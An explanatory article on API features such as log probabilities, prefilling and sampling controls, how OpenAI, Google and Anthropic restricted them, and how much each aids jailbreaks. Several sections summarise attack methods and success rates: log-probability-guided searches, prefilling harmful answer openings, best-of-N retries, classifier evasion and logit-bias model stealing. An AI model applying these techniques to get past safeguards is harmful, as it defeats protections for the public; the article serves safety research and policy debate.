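# API access for AI researchers and the risk of jailbreaks: log probabilities, prefilling and sampling controls

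## What are log probabilities, prefilling and sampling controls, and who still offers them?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. Most people use these models in a chat window, but researchers and software developers usually use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send text and a list of settings to the provider's servers and get a reply. The provider decides which settings a request may contain and what the servers return besides the reply.

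A few of those settings matter much more to researchers than to ordinary customers. Log probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text. Prefilling lets the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Sampling controls determine how the model picks the next piece of text from the candidates. Outsiders can use these features to measure a model's confidence, test how firmly its safety training holds, and check that the provider is serving the model it advertises. They also make some jailbreaks easier. A jailbreak is an input or setting that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each restricted or withdrew some of these features. People disagree about whether the gain in safety justifies the loss to research, and about whether approved researchers could keep access to features withdrawn from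 the public.

### From scores to a chosen token

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary commonly runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores, called logits, can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

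$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can set if the API allows it. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The server draws a token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the model computes the next set of logits.

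At temperature 0.5, the formula divides each logit by 0.5, which gives 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2, they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking of the tokens never changes, but the third token's chance rises from about 1 in 63 at temperature 0.5 to almost 1 in 5 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Temperature 1 leaves the logits unchanged, so it is the natural setting for studying the model's own distribution.

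Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The server keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With $p$ = 0.9 in the toy example, the first token (0.67) is not enough, but the first two total 0.91, so the server drops the third. The remaining two then have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

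Default settings also matter. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The change is trivial for someone drafting emails, but a researcher estimating how often a model does something rare may never see tokens in the least likely 1% of the probability distribution, however often they repeat the request.

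### Log probabilities

A log probability (often "logprob") is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token at a given point. It is never above zero, and likelier tokens have values closer to zero. For the toy example at temperature 1, the log probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. At this temperature, each log probability is the token's logit minus a constant that all the tokens share (about 2.41 in this case). The gaps between the log probabilities are therefore the same as the gaps between the logits, which are exactly 1 here. Someone who has the log probabilities knows the logits up to that constant.

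Most APIs that return log probabilities return only the top k, meaning those of the k likeliest next tokens. With k = 2 the user of the toy model would receive −0.41 and −1.41 and could work out that 0.09 of the probability remains. With three tokens that settles everything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 it does not, because the remainder spreads over 99,998 tokens in unknown shares. If the question is whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no" as its next word, five values will usually do. If the interesting token sits in twelfth place, a list of twenty contains it and a list of five leaves it out. (The setting only affects what the API reports. Unlike top-k sampling, it has no influence on which token the server draws.)

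A user without log probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often each token appears, but this is slow. For a token with a true probability of 0.09, a thousand requests give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.009, while one request with log probabilities gives the probability directly. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will most likely not appear in a thousand requests. Counting recovers the model's own probabilities only if the temperature is 1 and top-p excludes no tokens, so the user needs to control these settings or at least know their defaults.

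### Scoring a supplied text

Log probabilities also make it possible to ask how probable the model finds a text that somebody else wrote, without letting the model write anything. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

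where $c$ is the context that comes before the text, such as a question. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The log probabilities are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, and they add up to −2.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09 for the answer as a whole. Longer texts nearly always score lower, simply because they contain more terms, so researchers often divide by the number of tokens before comparing texts of different lengths.

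Scoring involves no random sampling, so two people who score the same text on the same model should get the same number, apart from small numerical noise in the hardware. A researcher can also compare the scores of a harmful answer and a refusal, even if the model would almost never write the harmful one.

Scoring a text requires log probabilities for tokens that the user supplies, but an API may return them only for tokens that the model writes. If the API also allows prefilling, the user can work around this by supplying the first token of the text as the start of the reply, requesting one more token, and looking for the text's second token in the top-k list. They then supply the first two tokens and look for the third, and so on. This method takes one request per token and fails whenever the wanted token is outside the top k, so cutting the list from twenty values to five makes it fail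 more often.

### Prefilling

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long sequence of tokens, in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Normally the server ends the sequence with the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model writes from there. With prefilling, the user supplies text to go after that marker, and the turn stays open. The model then continues from the user's last token as if it had written the opening itself.

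Developers have used prefilling for harmless purposes, such as getting machine-readable data. Prefilling an opening curly bracket more or less guarantees that the model will not begin with a pleasantry. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists several uses for prefills, including setting an output format, skipping preambles, continuing an interrupted reply and getting past unwanted refusals. The last use also interests attackers, because a prefill that overcomes a mistaken refusal might also overcome a justified one.

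A prefill fixes the first tokens of the reply that the model is currently writing. In the notation above, the user chooses $x_1$ to $x_m$ and the model generates only the tokens from $x_{m+1}$ onwards. This differs from inventing earlier turns of a conversation. Most chat APIs do not store the conversation between requests, so the user's program sends the whole history each time and can include replies that the model never gave. Those invented replies are finished turns, and the model still generates every token of its reply to the next user message.

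An API can therefore block prefilling and still accept invented history. Anthropic's error message for a rejected prefill reads, in part, "The conversation must end with a user message", a rule that applies only to the last turn. Anthropic has since added a separate check on earlier turns. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the API returns an error if a user edits earlier messages and then sends back reasoning blocks that the model produced after the edited point. A history without such blocks passes this check, so it limits editing real conversations more than inventing new ones.

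### Three levels of access

Researchers classify access to a model by how much of its inner workings they can see. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log probabilities. White-box access means seeing the model's weights (the numbers set during training), activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input) and gradients (how the output would change if the weights or the input changed slightly).

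Adding log probabilities to an ordinary API changes it from black-box to grey-box access. Prefilling and sampling controls fit this scheme less neatly because they give the user more control without showing the user more, so a black-box API may offer both.

### What the leading APIs offer in December 2026

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which GPT, Gemini and Claude models return log probabilities, up to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The companies' documentation covers GPT-6 and the newer Claude models. In the table, "reasoning" means the text a model generates before it answers, which providers also call thinking.

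| Model and release date | Log probabilities | Control over the output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Top 20 | Temperature and top-p adjustable |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | None | Temperature and top-p fixed |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Top 5, in some configurations | GPT-5.2: temperature and top-p adjustable with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (September 2026), GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) | Apparently available, with reasoning off | Temperature and top-p adjustable with reasoning off |
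| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | None | Temperature and top-p fixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Top 20 | Outside Hsiao's list |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | None | Outside Hsiao's list |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | None | Prefilling accepted; sampling settings adjustable |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | None | Prefilling refused; sampling settings adjustable |
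| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | None | Prefilling and non-default sampling settings refused |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | None | Prefilling and non-default sampling settings refused; reasoning always on in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | The whole vocabulary | Everything adjustable |

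OpenAI has tied the features to a setting called reasoning effort, which governs how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the log probability settings from any request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so developers cannot use any of these settings with them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its 3 September entry that Astra does not support custom temperature, custom top-p or log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none". The guide implies that they then return log probabilities, but does not say so outright or give a number.

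Even on the favourable reading, the only log probabilities that remain come from OpenAI's cheaper models, in a mode that skips reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to medium reasoning effort, so researchers who use its log probabilities are studying the model in a different mode from the one most customers use. On 24 November OpenAI began recommending the newer GPT-6.2 family for production use, and researchers should check its settings rather than assume that the GPT-6 rules still apply.

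Hsiao's maximum of five tokens for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, marked "config dependent", is also uncertain. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that asking GPT-5.4 for top log probabilities produced an error, and that the API returned only the log probability of the token it had drawn. The two accounts may describe different configurations or dates. One user's report is weak evidence, but a single value for the drawn token is much less useful than five because it leaves out the alternatives. Users have also had to piece together the rules for sampling settings. A user's table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as allowing temperature and top-p at effort "none", while OpenAI's earlier reasoning models generally allow neither.

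Google's change was more abrupt. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned twenty values in June 2025, but Gemini 3.0 Pro returned none that November. (Hsiao's main text puts the withdrawal at 3.1 Pro, but the detailed list in the appendix shows that 3.0 Pro already returned none.) The list ends with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it does not cover Google's later models.

Claude has never returned log probabilities, but Anthropic restricted prefilling and sampling controls during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, was the first model in the series to reject prefills, and Sonnet 4.6 followed on 17 February. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, rejected any temperature, top-p or top-k value other than the default, and Anthropic restated this rule for Opus 4.8 on 28 May. In August Anthropic removed the three parameters from the main request methods of its Python software library. Claude Haiku 4.5 still accepts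 prefills, but Anthropic is retiring older models from the API one by one and had scheduled Sonnet 4.5, which also accepts prefills, for retirement on 30 November.

The third step concerns reasoning, which users of Claude Opus 5, released in July, could still switch off at all but the two highest effort levels. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the removal of that option first among the changes that can break existing programs. Claude Fable 5 had already lacked the option since June, and a comparison of current models in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* marks reasoning as always on for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. When reasoning is always on, the model may generate reasoning before the visible answer. The user cannot write this reasoning and, by default, does not see it, because the API returns it with the text omitted.

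Organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes do not regain the controls. Only they can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but it rejects prefills, and Anthropic tells its users to leave out the sampling settings.

Whether a forbidden setting produces an error also depends on how the request reaches the model. Anthropic's own API returns an error. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many providers' models through a single interface, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed. A researcher who sets the temperature to zero there, expecting near-identical answers every time, gets ordinary random sampling and no warning. Published results that report a temperature for a recent model are therefore worth double-checking.

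Open-weight models, in the last row of the table, are the exception to all of this. Anyone can download their parameters, and whoever runs one has the logits for the entire vocabulary at every step, can score any text directly, and can start the reply with any tokens they like. Hsiao tested five: two sizes of gpt-oss, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 4. But a researcher who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company uses it through an API, and the host decides which of these features to offer.

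## How much do the features help an attacker?

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that get a harmful answer. The rate depends on the requests, the number of tries and the strictness of the judge (usually another language model), so rates from different papers are usually hard to compare. To measure one feature's effect, researchers have to run the same attack on the same model with and without the feature. A few have done so, mostly on models from 2023 to 2025. Their results suggest that prefilling helps attackers a good deal, log probabilities help less than people thought in 2024, and control over temperature helps only a little.

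### Log probabilities

Automated jailbreak searches vary the wording of a request and keep the variations that work better. Nearly every try on a well-trained model ends in a refusal, and if the API returns only text, the refusals give little indication of which wording came closer. If a new wording raises the chance of a compliant first word from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, someone counting replies would need many thousands of requests to notice. With log probabilities, they could see the value for that word rise from −6.9 to −6.2 after one request for each wording, provided the word is in the top-k list. A search program can therefore detect small improvements and build on them.

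In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested such a search on 50 harmful requests. They counted a success only when GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the highest possible score. On GPT-4 Turbo, a hand-written prompt worked for 28% of the requests, and adding the search raised this to 96%, even though the API returned at most twenty log probabilities. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open-weight model, the rate went from 0% to 100%.

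But some of the success came from the hand-written prompts rather than the search. The original prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo every time without any search. It never worked on GPT-4o, and adding the search hardly helped. Rewriting the prompt by hand raised the success rate on GPT-4o to 72%, and adding the search to the new prompt raised it to 100%.

These figures compare results with and without a search, so they don't show whether a search without log probabilities would have done as well. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* by rerunning the 2024 method and comparing it with a search guided only by the model's written replies.

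| Model | No search | Search with log probabilities | Search with text replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% |

The text-only search did at least as well on every model that allowed a comparison. It did much better on GPT-4.1 mini, perhaps because the older method pushes the model towards an openly agreeable first word, which may trigger its defences. The same team also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model is processing. The text-only search succeeded in 75% of these cases on GPT-4o, compared with 77% using log probabilities, and it did better than the log-probability method on GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B.

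This is the best evidence that withholding log probabilities does little to stop jailbreaks, but it has gaps. Three of the four jailbreak comparisons are ties at 100%, so they can't show whether one method is stronger on a harder target. The jailbreak results give query counts only for the text-only search (5 to 79 on average), so log probabilities might still save an attacker time or money. The text-only search also depends on useful feedback from the model, which GPT-4o mini refused to give during jailbreak attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could train other models to refuse too, but this training would not hide log probabilities, which only the API can withhold.

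Withholding log probabilities also protects a provider only from searches run on its own model. Andriushchenko and colleagues took attack text they had found using GPT-4's log probabilities and tried it on Claude, which returns none. The text worked for 96% to 100% of requests on four Claude models and for none on the other two, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Anyone can run the same kind of search on an open-weight model and hope the text it finds also works on the provider's model.

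### Prefilling

Prefilling works because much of a model's safety training acts on the first few words of the reply. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance that the model begins to comply times the chance that it continues once it has begun. If these are 0.001 and 0.6, the model gives a harmful answer 6 times in 10,000. A prefill that supplies a compliant beginning raises the first number to 1, so the chance of a harmful answer becomes 0.6. Training that lowers only the first number therefore makes a model look very safe in ordinary use but doesn't protect it against prefilling.

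*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time came close to this pattern. It compared the probabilities that safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and the original models gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases, and those phrases accounted for much of the model's safety. Prefilling a refusal in the original Llama model, which had no safety training, cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.

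The way models are trained plausibly explains this. People who write training examples don't write replies that start helping with a bomb and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own replies, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama model further on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts out harmful and turns into a refusal. This cut the success rate of prefilling between 5 and 40 tokens of a harmful answer from 42–57% to 3–5%. It also weakened attacks that vary the sampling settings (from 55% to 11% on the same set of requests) and attacks that search for wordings that make a compliant opening more likely (from 37% to 18%), because all of these attacks gain from getting past the opening words.

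*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed this diagnosis using much longer prefills, but concluded that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the reply. Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper treats as deeply trained, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. A version of Gemma 2 with deeper training still refused 58% of requests from one standard set after 500 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary version.

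These numbers probably overstate how much the features help an attacker. The researchers counted stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, and a reply without one is not necessarily useful to a criminal. They also took the long prefills from a GPT model they had trained to answer every harmful request. An attacker who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has a source for the rest of it. Short prefills are the more practical threat because they don't require such a source.

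Newer training methods help against short prefills, but unevenly. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, but stayed above 83% for one of the five, Llama3-8B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between tokens 20 and 100, which makes models more resistant to prefilling. Models seem to recognise the harm even when they comply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a model under a prefilling attack internally represents the request as just as harmful as the requests it refuses.

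#### Open-weight models in 2026

The largest test of prefilling so far is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. It covered 50 models from six providers and 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used 23 types of prefill with five variants of each, and counted a success only if two separate judge models both rated the answer as seriously harmful. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, matching the number of tries with one.

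An attacker who could use all the prefills succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost every recent model. The best single type of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Across six models, the most effective type of prefill succeeded on an average of 74% of requests, compared with about 20% for a generic agreeable opening.

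How much of this was due to prefilling depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests within 115 tries without prefilling, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably without prefilling, so prefilling could add much more.

Reasoning models behaved differently. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the model often wrote detailed harmful content in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. They counted this as a successful attack, which is fair for an open-weight model because the user can read the reasoning. On a closed API that hides the reasoning, the attacker would see only the refusal.

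The most resistant reasoning model was Qwen3-Next Thinking, where attacks succeeded on 75% of requests when the attacker could try every general-purpose prefill. Prefills in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning succeeded only 25% of the time, but the rate rose to at least 99% when the attack bypassed the reasoning stage. Bypassing it also made the model worse at difficult tasks. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 96% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. A prefill tailored to the model avoided most of that loss and still succeeded 92% of the time. Reasoning therefore offers some protection, but much less if the attacker can control or skip it.

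An attacker using an open-weight model also has other options besides prefilling. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three models from which other people had removed the safeguards by editing the weights. These versions answered 78% to 98% of the harmful requests without prefilling, roughly the same share as the original models answered with it.

#### Closed models

*Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a like-for-like test on closed models. It ran an existing text-only attack on six models that accepted prefills, then ran it again with a fixed prefill added. The table shows success rates on 520 requests, as judged by a language model.

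| Model | Fixed prefill alone | Text-only attack alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 57% | 82% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 76% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 37% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 64% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 38% | 73% |

Prefilling added 6 to 14 percentage points on five of the models and 35 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Used alone, prefilling was the weaker attack on every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it rarely worked on Claude. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's replies to their more elaborate prefills often stopped after a few words, and suspected that a separate filter was cutting the replies short.

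The 2024 results on Claude look more dramatic. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefilling with their hand-written prompt and reached a 100% attack success rate on every Claude model they tried, including the two that had completely resisted transferred attack text. They allowed repeated tries, up to 100 on Claude 2.1, and warned that the judge wrongly counted some of that model's answers as harmful. Prefilling seems most useful when added to another attack.

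TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting* (2026), a more recent test by a security company, also found low success rates for prefilling alone. It covers 11 models from four providers. Three blocked the attack at the API. On the others, the success rate ranged from 0.5% (GPT-4o mini) to 15.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The OpenAI figures are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues list GPT-4o among the models that do not support prefilling. The API may have treated the supplied text as a finished earlier reply, a weaker form of control.

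### Sampling controls and repeated tries

Because models choose their words partly at random, a request that fails once may succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and $n$ = 100, the chance that every try fails is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sampling controls can help the attacker by making replies more varied. A higher temperature or top-p gives unlikely openings a better chance, including ones that are not refusals.

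The formula works only if $p$ is the same for every request. Suppose that $p$ is 0.02 for half of the requests in a test and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.01, but 100 tries succeed on only about 43% of the requests, because no number of tries helps with the second half. The tries also have to differ from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the model at temperature 0 on an unchanging prompt, so the hundred supposed tries differed only through small irregularities in how the server processed them. The researchers had to repeat the whole experiment at temperature 1.

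In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often repeated attempts succeed without log probabilities or prefilling. They sent up to 10,000 superficially altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests. The attack succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a single unaltered request had succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 versions per request, it succeeded for 50% of the requests on GPT-4o and cost $9 in total.

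Hughes and colleagues also repeated the attack at temperature 0. On text models, the success rate fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Most of the variety came from the altered wording, so randomness in the reply mattered less. This is the most direct evidence on temperature, and it does not strongly support removing the control. An API that fixes the temperature at 1, the usual default, still gives attackers the more effective of the two settings tested. It does deny them higher temperatures, which Hughes and colleagues did not test.

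Repeating a request without changing it is weaker but can still work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an apparent success rate of 100% for unchanged requests when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal reading by the researchers. Other results that rely on spotting refusals may also be inflated.

Researchers disagree about how success grows with more tries. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law and used it to predict the result of 10,000 text tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, and notes that earlier work had not studied how this growth depends on temperature.

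### Attacks that need none of the features

Attackers were breaking the leading models with ordinary text throughout the period when providers withdrew these features. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found jailbreaks for every system they examined. The effort varied greatly, and over six months the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, which Davies attributed to investment in safeguards.

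By mid-2026, some companies' models were much easier to jailbreak than others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by an expert, all sent through ordinary API requests. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biology or cyberattacks. The random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an estimated $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

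Gemini 3.1 Pro returns no log probabilities, and it was still cheap to break. Nor can missing features explain why the Claude and GPT models held up, since the attacks did not rely on them. The difference must lie in the safeguards themselves. (Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a clean result does not mean that a model is secure.)

Some of the strongest safeguards are classifiers, separate models that read requests or replies and block the harmful ones. Even these can fail when an attacker has very little information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated attack that got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI by learning only whether they had blocked each input. It took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts that the companies had exempted from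 bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been banned long before that. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this attack evaded Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time, while most other jailbreaks rarely did.

Log probabilities, prefilling and sampling controls act on the model that writes the answer, and they give an attacker no direct information about how a separate classifier will rate that answer. The institute's testers used a basic, hand-made jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals, and described this as much easier than beating the classifier. On a well-defended system, the features would therefore mainly help an attacker overcome refusals, which is the easier step. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested a model behind current classifiers with and without a feature.

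## Are jailbreaks the only reason providers withdraw them?

Providers also withdraw these features for other reasons. Google and OpenAI restricted log probabilities in 2024 after researchers used them to copy part of a model. Anthropic limited editing of past conversations in 2026 to stop competitors from training on Claude's hidden reasoning. Providers have also dropped controls they consider unnecessary. But Anthropic has given little explanation for ending prefilling, and Google does not appear to have published any reason for ending log probabilities in Gemini 3. The motive matters because each problem has a different remedy, and some remedies hinder researchers much less than removing a feature does.

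### Model theft

A language model computes its logits in two stages. Most of the network condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's width. The last layer, a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns that list into logits:

$$z = W\,g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of $h$ numbers for the text $x$. The vocabulary is much larger than the width $h$, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If $g(x)$ is $(a, b)$, the logits are $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The third is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so all possible outputs lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who knew nothing about the model could collect the logits for several prompts, find that scaling and adding two of the sets produces all the others, and conclude that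 the width is 2.

The same method works on real models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried it on open-weight models whose widths they could check. For a model with a width of 2,048, the outputs stopped adding new directions after about 2,048 prompts, apart from rounding noise.

Commercial APIs returned only the top few log probabilities, so the team also needed a setting called logit bias, which adds a number of the user's choice to the logits of chosen tokens. A large bias $B$ lifts four unlikely tokens into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was already the likeliest. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log probabilities that the API returns, then

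$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each request therefore reveals four logits relative to $R$, and the attacker can repeat this with other tokens to cover the whole vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding the width takes far fewer, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width.

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

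| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The copies of the last layer were accurate except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, because many combinations of $W$ and $g$ produce exactly the same outputs.

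Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000. Their measurement gave a number between 4,600 and 4,650. They chose 4,096 as an educated guess because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the estimate up.

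Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of the attack and no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer. But a model's width gives some indication of its total size, which companies like to keep secret. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should keep the feature anyway, because the same measurements let customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

Google and OpenAI both responded to the attack by limiting the use of log probabilities together with logit bias. The attack's discoverers give the timeline on a web page that is also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They warned the companies in December 2023, Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user worked out that logit bias still affected which token the API drew but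 no longer altered the log probabilities it returned. The trick therefore fails, because a bias can no longer lift an unlikely token into the reported list.

Neither company had to withdraw log probabilities to do this, and OpenAI still returned the top twenty for GPT-4.1 a year later. Hiding log probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack either. With logit bias but no log probabilities, the best method Carlini and colleagues found needed 3.7 requests per logit instead of 0.25, or about 15 times as many. Removing logit bias does stop the attack, according to Finlayson and colleagues. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it was not vulnerable. This kind of theft therefore explains the changes of 2024 but is a poor explanation for the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026.

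OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023. Its API could return log probabilities for the tokens in a user's prompt, which made it easy to score a supplied text. OpenAI ended this by blocking the combination of two settings, while still allowing each separately. Carlini and colleagues cite the change as a precedent for their proposed defence, but do not say why OpenAI made it.

Log probabilities can also reveal smaller secrets, even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used twenty log probabilities from a single request to determine the number format in which a model computes its logits. They found that OpenAI had moved from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o. A provider might prefer to hide this, but it does not seem a sufficient reason to withdraw log probabilities. Carlini and colleagues warned that the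 sampling controls temperature and top-k, if unrestricted, might also reveal logits over a series of requests, but they did not test this.

### Distillation

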